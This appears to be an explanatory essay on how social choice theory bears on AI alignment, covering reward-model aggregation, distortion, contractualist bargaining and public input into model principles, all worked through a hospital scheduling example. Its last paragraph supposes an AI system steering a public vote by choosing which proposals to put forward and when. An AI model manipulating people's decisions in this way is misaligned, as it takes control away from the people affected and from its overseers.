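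| S | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| W | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| L | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

W gets the highest score, although 60% of raters put S first. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for W, 1.24 for S and 0 for L. These scores imply that only 42% of raters prefer S to W. If nobody had mentioned the lottery, S would have won by 60 to 40, so the reward model breaks Arrow's second condition. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes the same point about this kind of training in general.

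W is a reasonable choice here, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank S last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them, though critics say that this rewards blandness. But developers may not realise that they have chosen this rule. Many first replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's verdict, which looks like a way to remove noise. In the example, that step would change the winner from W to S, because a majority prefers S to each of the other two answers.

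The result can also depend on how many versions of an answer the raters see. The numbers in the table would be the same if the third option were a clumsier wording of W that everyone liked slightly less. Language models produce many near-duplicates like this. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but developers then have to decide how close two answers must be to count as similar.

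Real reward models can't set each score separately, because they have to score answers that nobody has rated. As a result, a model can give a lower score to an answer that every rater prefers. The proof uses constructed cases and doesn't show how often this happens in practice. For the three equal groups in the voting cycle, all the average win rates are 50%, so the ideal scores are identical and small chance differences in training would determine which rule scored highest.

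### Votes don't show how much people care

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two booking systems. System A works only through an app, while system B also has a phone line, which makes the app a little slower. Sixty people rate A at 1 and B at 0.9. Forty people who can't use the app rate A at 0 and B at 1.

A majority vote picks A by 60 to 40, but B has the higher total value. A's total is 60 × 1 + 40 × 0 = 60, and B's is 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 1 = 94. The vote ignores that the 60 people who prefer A would barely notice the difference, while the other 40 would be unable to book under A. A reward model would also pick A if the raters always chose the system they preferred.

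The reward model can do better when people choose less consistently. Someone who finds two options almost equally good will often pick either one, while someone who finds one of them useless will hardly ever pick it. Suppose everyone chooses according to the Boltzmann formula with a β of 5, where a higher β means that people more reliably pick what they prefer. The 60 people who slightly prefer A then choose it only 62% of the time, and the 40 who strongly prefer B choose A less than 1% of the time. A wins 38% of all comparisons, so the reward model picks B. With a β of 20, A wins 53% and the reward model picks A again.

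Researchers measure the loss from this missing information with a ratio called distortion, which is the highest average value that any choice could achieve divided by the average value of the choice actually made. If the hospital picks A, the distortion is 94/60, or about 1.6. Theorists usually look for the highest distortion that could occur across everything people might want.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. When β is 5, even the best method may achieve only about 40% of the possible average value. When β is large, standard reward-model training can produce about twice this minimum distortion. If developers also require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do to preserve its general abilities, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human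 feedback stays near the limit with or without this requirement. It trains a model to produce answers that hold up best in head-to-head comparisons against any competitor, which is how a maximal lottery works.

A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favorable to the standard method. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the original model tends to give. This could happen if a hospital had raters compare letters from one model and used their judgments to train another with a very different style. Without this mismatch, a version of standard training with capped rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible result. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the second is more a refinement than a dispute. Both papers analyze worst cases, and neither estimates how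 much value real chatbots lose.

Asking people for slightly more information could reduce the loss. Two answers will each win about half of the comparisons if everyone is indifferent between them, but also if half the people love one and the rest love the other. A single comparison per person can't distinguish these situations. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can, under certain assumptions, reveal the mix of preferences in the population. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

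### Is one person's point worth the same as another's?

Adding up people's ratings, which is how B gets its total of 94, assumes that a point means the same for everyone. Suppose the hospital instead rescales each person's ratings so that their worse option counts as 0 and their better one as 1. The 60 people's rating of B then falls from 0.9 to 0, and A wins by 60 to 40, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

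*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) argues that people's utilities are comparable only if they can be expressed in a common unit, and that the best-known methods of combining preferences differ only in which unit they implicitly use. A hospital, for example, might measure the benefit of treatment in days of pain avoided or in pounds that patients would pay. Measuring in pounds would favour richer patients. A capable AI system could work out the result in every unit, but it would have no factual basis for calling one unit correct.

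Ratings also give people a reason to exaggerate. If the 60 people realised that the phone line was about to win, they could rate it at 0 and get the app-only system. One way to remove this incentive is to pick one person at random and follow their choice, because people can then only lose by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that a single trained model can reproduce the expected effects of such a draw. In the booking example, though, the draw would pick the app-only system 60% of the time, so the average total value would be 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 94 = 73.6, about a fifth less than the 94 patients would get from the phone line.

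### Looking for terms everyone could accept

Contractualists look for rules that the people affected could fairly agree to, rather than adding up value. The 40 people who can't use the app would have no reason to agree to A, however much the others liked it. The other 60 lose little under B, so they would struggle to justify rejecting the phone line.

Economists' formula for the simplest kind of bargain multiplies together how much each person gains compared with having no agreement, and selects the option with the largest product. Suppose that without an agreement there is no new booking system, and everyone rates that outcome at 0. The product for A is 1⁶⁰ × 0⁴⁰ = 0, because 40 people gain nothing. For B it is 0.9⁶⁰ × 1⁴⁰, or about 0.002, so the formula selects B.

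Multiplying also avoids part of the problem with units. If one person's ratings are all ten times as high, the products for A and B both grow tenfold and their order stays the same. People can still cheat by pretending an option they mildly dislike is worthless to them.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems use quick approximations of fair agreement and save the more demanding ones for cases that need them. Having the affected people negotiate, as in a citizens' assembly, takes the most time and effort, and a hospital can't assemble every patient each time a surgeon falls ill. Simulating the negotiation takes less. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same thing, or applying a rule that earlier negotiations produced, takes less still.

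Suppose the hospital has a rule that patients must get at least two days' notice of an operation, and a slot opens up for tomorrow morning. Usually the agent should just follow the rule and leave the slot to the emergency list. But if the next patient in line lives across the road and has asked staff to call at any hour, the agent would only have to think briefly about what the rule is for to see that nobody would object to calling her.

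Levine and colleagues tested this idea on four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. Following the usual rule was right in the 120 easy cases, while in the 120 hard ones breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protected. Models told to follow rules used little computation and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but used the most computation. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and computation, and the smallest model benefited most from this instruction.

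The experiment shows that models can adjust their effort to the case, but it is weak evidence that they find fair agreements. The researchers decided the right answers themselves, without hearing from any actual colleague who might have minded about the file. For the hard cases, they used the answer that a simulated negotiation should produce, which gave an advantage to the models told to simulate one.

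Levine and colleagues also suggest choosing a method by a formula, the expected product of everyone's gains minus the cost of the method. This brings back the problem of units, since multiplying one person's ratings by ten now makes extra thought look more worthwhile. With 100 people, the product can also be tiny, like the 0.002 for system B, so almost any cost would outweigh it. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make the idea precise, and it would need changes before a hospital could use it.

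### When people don't agree

Contractualism is less helpful when no option suits everyone. Suppose the hospital already puts the longest wait first (W), and the three groups from the voting cycle try to negotiate a new rule. Group 2 would lose from any change because W is its favourite, so no deal benefits everyone and W stays. If the hospital had started with S, group 1 would have blocked any change. The starting point decides the outcome, even though it may be an accident of history.

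Each side in a bargain judges a deal against what would happen without one, so people who are comfortable with the present arrangement have the most power. One remedy is to choose a fairer baseline, for example by asking what patients would accept if the hospital had no rule yet. But the groups could disagree about the baseline too, and someone would have to settle that disagreement.

The groups may agree more easily if they can combine the rules. The hospital could reserve a third of its routine slots for each rule, so that every group gets part of what it wants. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes something similar for training AI models, so that each view has influence in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Combining rules works for theatre slots, but not for a decision that can go only one way, such as whether to let software cancel operations. Proportional systems also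 give influence to unjust views.

People can also agree in advance on what to do if talks fail. Those who can't agree on a rule may still accept a vote, a random draw or a decision by the hospital's board, especially before they know who would benefit. An AI agent needs a fallback like this as much as a committee does. Without one, it may reach an agreement that real patients would have rejected, because simulated patients can't leave the negotiation. Digital twins don't yet model individuals accurately enough for a hospital to treat a twin's consent as the patient's own.

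### Asking the public for principles

Several projects have asked members of the public what principles AI models should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), participants proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals, and the researchers used the resulting principles to train a language model. The model showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

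For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers to prompts on subjects where values differ. Each person looked at between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

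OpenAI decided what to do with the changes that the answers suggested, adopting some, postponing some and rejecting others. It never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. Participants had also judged each answer in isolation, without considering wider effects such as mass political persuasion, which OpenAI weighed in its own review.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the reasons for these judgments. The participants had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The researchers published a full set of criteria, including contradictory ones, and a short version with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. In a follow-up with 982 people, the answer that scored higher on the criteria matched an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time.

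The researchers acknowledge that the short version often leaves out minority views. Yet it agreed with the crowd's overall ranking on 76% of pairs, compared with 75% for the full version. A developer who checked only the match with the crowd would have no reason to keep the minority's criteria. If the short version leaves out patients who can't use the hospital's app, they could have no way to book.

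AI can also help people deliberate instead of just collecting their answers. The Habermas machine, which Halpern and colleagues mention, acts as a mediator to help a group find a shared position. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a language model interviews the participants. But people's positions may not last. Many of the teams OpenAI funded found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*. A hospital that consulted its patients only once might be following opinions they no longer hold.

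### Learning principles from people's reasons

A rater's choice between two answers doesn't reveal the principle behind it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to rephrase in English. The rater chose a longer answer that politely asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. A program given only this choice might conclude that people want more detail, but the rater had written that the shorter answer seemed snarky and dismissive.

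Bell and colleagues therefore built a system that learns principles from written reasons. A language model turns each reason into a general principle, and the software groups similar principles and summarises each group. It then keeps the principles that best predict the raters' choices. The researchers also added principles from people's descriptions of how they thought AI should behave in general, because people rarely comment on dangers they don't see in a well-behaved model.

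Of 51 people who compared the resulting list of ten principles with one that an older method had inferred from choices alone, 41 preferred the new list for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. But when 50 other people judged the principles one at a time, the two lists did about equally well, and the only clear difference, on fairness, favoured the older method.

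It isn't certain that the written reasons made the new list better. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new list, and those themes were far more common in the general statements than in the raters' reasons. So adding the general statements to the older method might have produced much of the same improvement. A principle can also fairly summarize what thousands of people wrote even though none of them has seen it. The researchers describe their lists as only candidates, which the people affected should discuss and ratify.

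### Agreed principles still need interpreting

Suppose the hospital's patients approve two principles: treat the greatest need first, and keep promised dates. Both seem sensible, but they conflict when a patient's condition worsens and the only available theatre slot has been promised to someone the hospital has already let down. Neither principle includes a rule for which takes priority, so whoever applies them has to decide.

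In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often principles conflict. They used two datasets of answer pairs that human raters had compared for safety, and had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project. At least two principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, the principles either agreed or favoured neither answer.

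Even when the principles agreed on an answer, the raters chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but that may be too harsh. The raters hadn't been given these 21 principles, and they may have cared about something not on the list. GPT-4o may also have misread some of the answers. When GPT-4o was tested as a rater, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because it was being compared with its own judgments.

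The study also compared how humans and models prioritised the principles when they conflicted. The researchers' own reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well, ranking 14–21% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the raters. But two small language models trained with those reward models ended up no closer to the raters' priorities than they were before training. One of them ranked 71% of the pairs in the opposite order in the first dataset. So a reward model can capture people's priorities while the system trained with it fails to learn them. These models are old and small, and the result may not hold for current ones.

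Razeghi (2026) adds in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that tests with fixed answers can miss the judgments that matter most. An agent facing the hospital's two principles might move the promised date, refuse to move it, ask a nurse to reassess both patients or look for a slot at another hospital. A test that offered only two prewritten letters would show which letter the agent preferred, but not whether it would think to ask the nurse. To find that out, the hospital would have to let the agent respond freely to realistic cases and have people review what it did.

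Judges also have to interpret vague and conflicting laws, but they give reasons, follow earlier decisions and can be overruled on appeal. Buyl and colleagues borrow from this approach. A hospital could have its agent record which principle it put first and why, and let a panel of patients and staff overturn the decision. Over time, the panel's rulings would make the principles more specific, though new kinds of conflict would still arise.

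### What could a more capable system take over?

Time and skill limit much of the work in these methods, so better AI could do more of it. It could interview every patient on the waiting list, notice that a proposed vote would produce a cycle in which every option loses to another, and show how the result would change with a different unit or baseline. It could also draft compromises that no committee had thought of. OpenAI found in 2025 that a human researcher noticed things its automated process missed, such as how people would want a model to respond to an indirect hint of suicide. But current models may well have caught up, and relying on human researchers becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

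Someone also has to decide whose views count, what happens if there is no agreement, and whether one strong preference should outweigh several weak ones. An AI system could recommend answers, but greater skill wouldn't give it the authority to make these decisions.

People may accept AI in some of these roles more readily than in others. Participants in Moral Graph Elicitation mostly thought it fair for a language model to interview them, whereas people in Britain slightly preferred public servants to decide welfare claims even when an AI program was equally fast and accurate. These studies examined different questions, so they don't prove that people are more willing to let AI gather views than make decisions. OpenAI similarly worries that its own process may not seem legitimate if it has many automated parts, because people find those parts harder to interpret.

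A final vote by the people affected would help, but the system could still influence the result if it wrote the proposal. Suppose the hospital currently uses the longest-wait rule, and the three groups from the voting cycle vote yes or no on one alternative. They would accept sickest first by two to one and reject the lottery by the same margin. If the hospital currently used sickest first, they would accept the lottery. A system that could predict these votes could often get people to accept the rule it was told to promote by choosing what to propose and when. The hospital could limit this power by letting patients make their own proposals, and by deciding how to break a cycle before anyone knows which rule that would favour.
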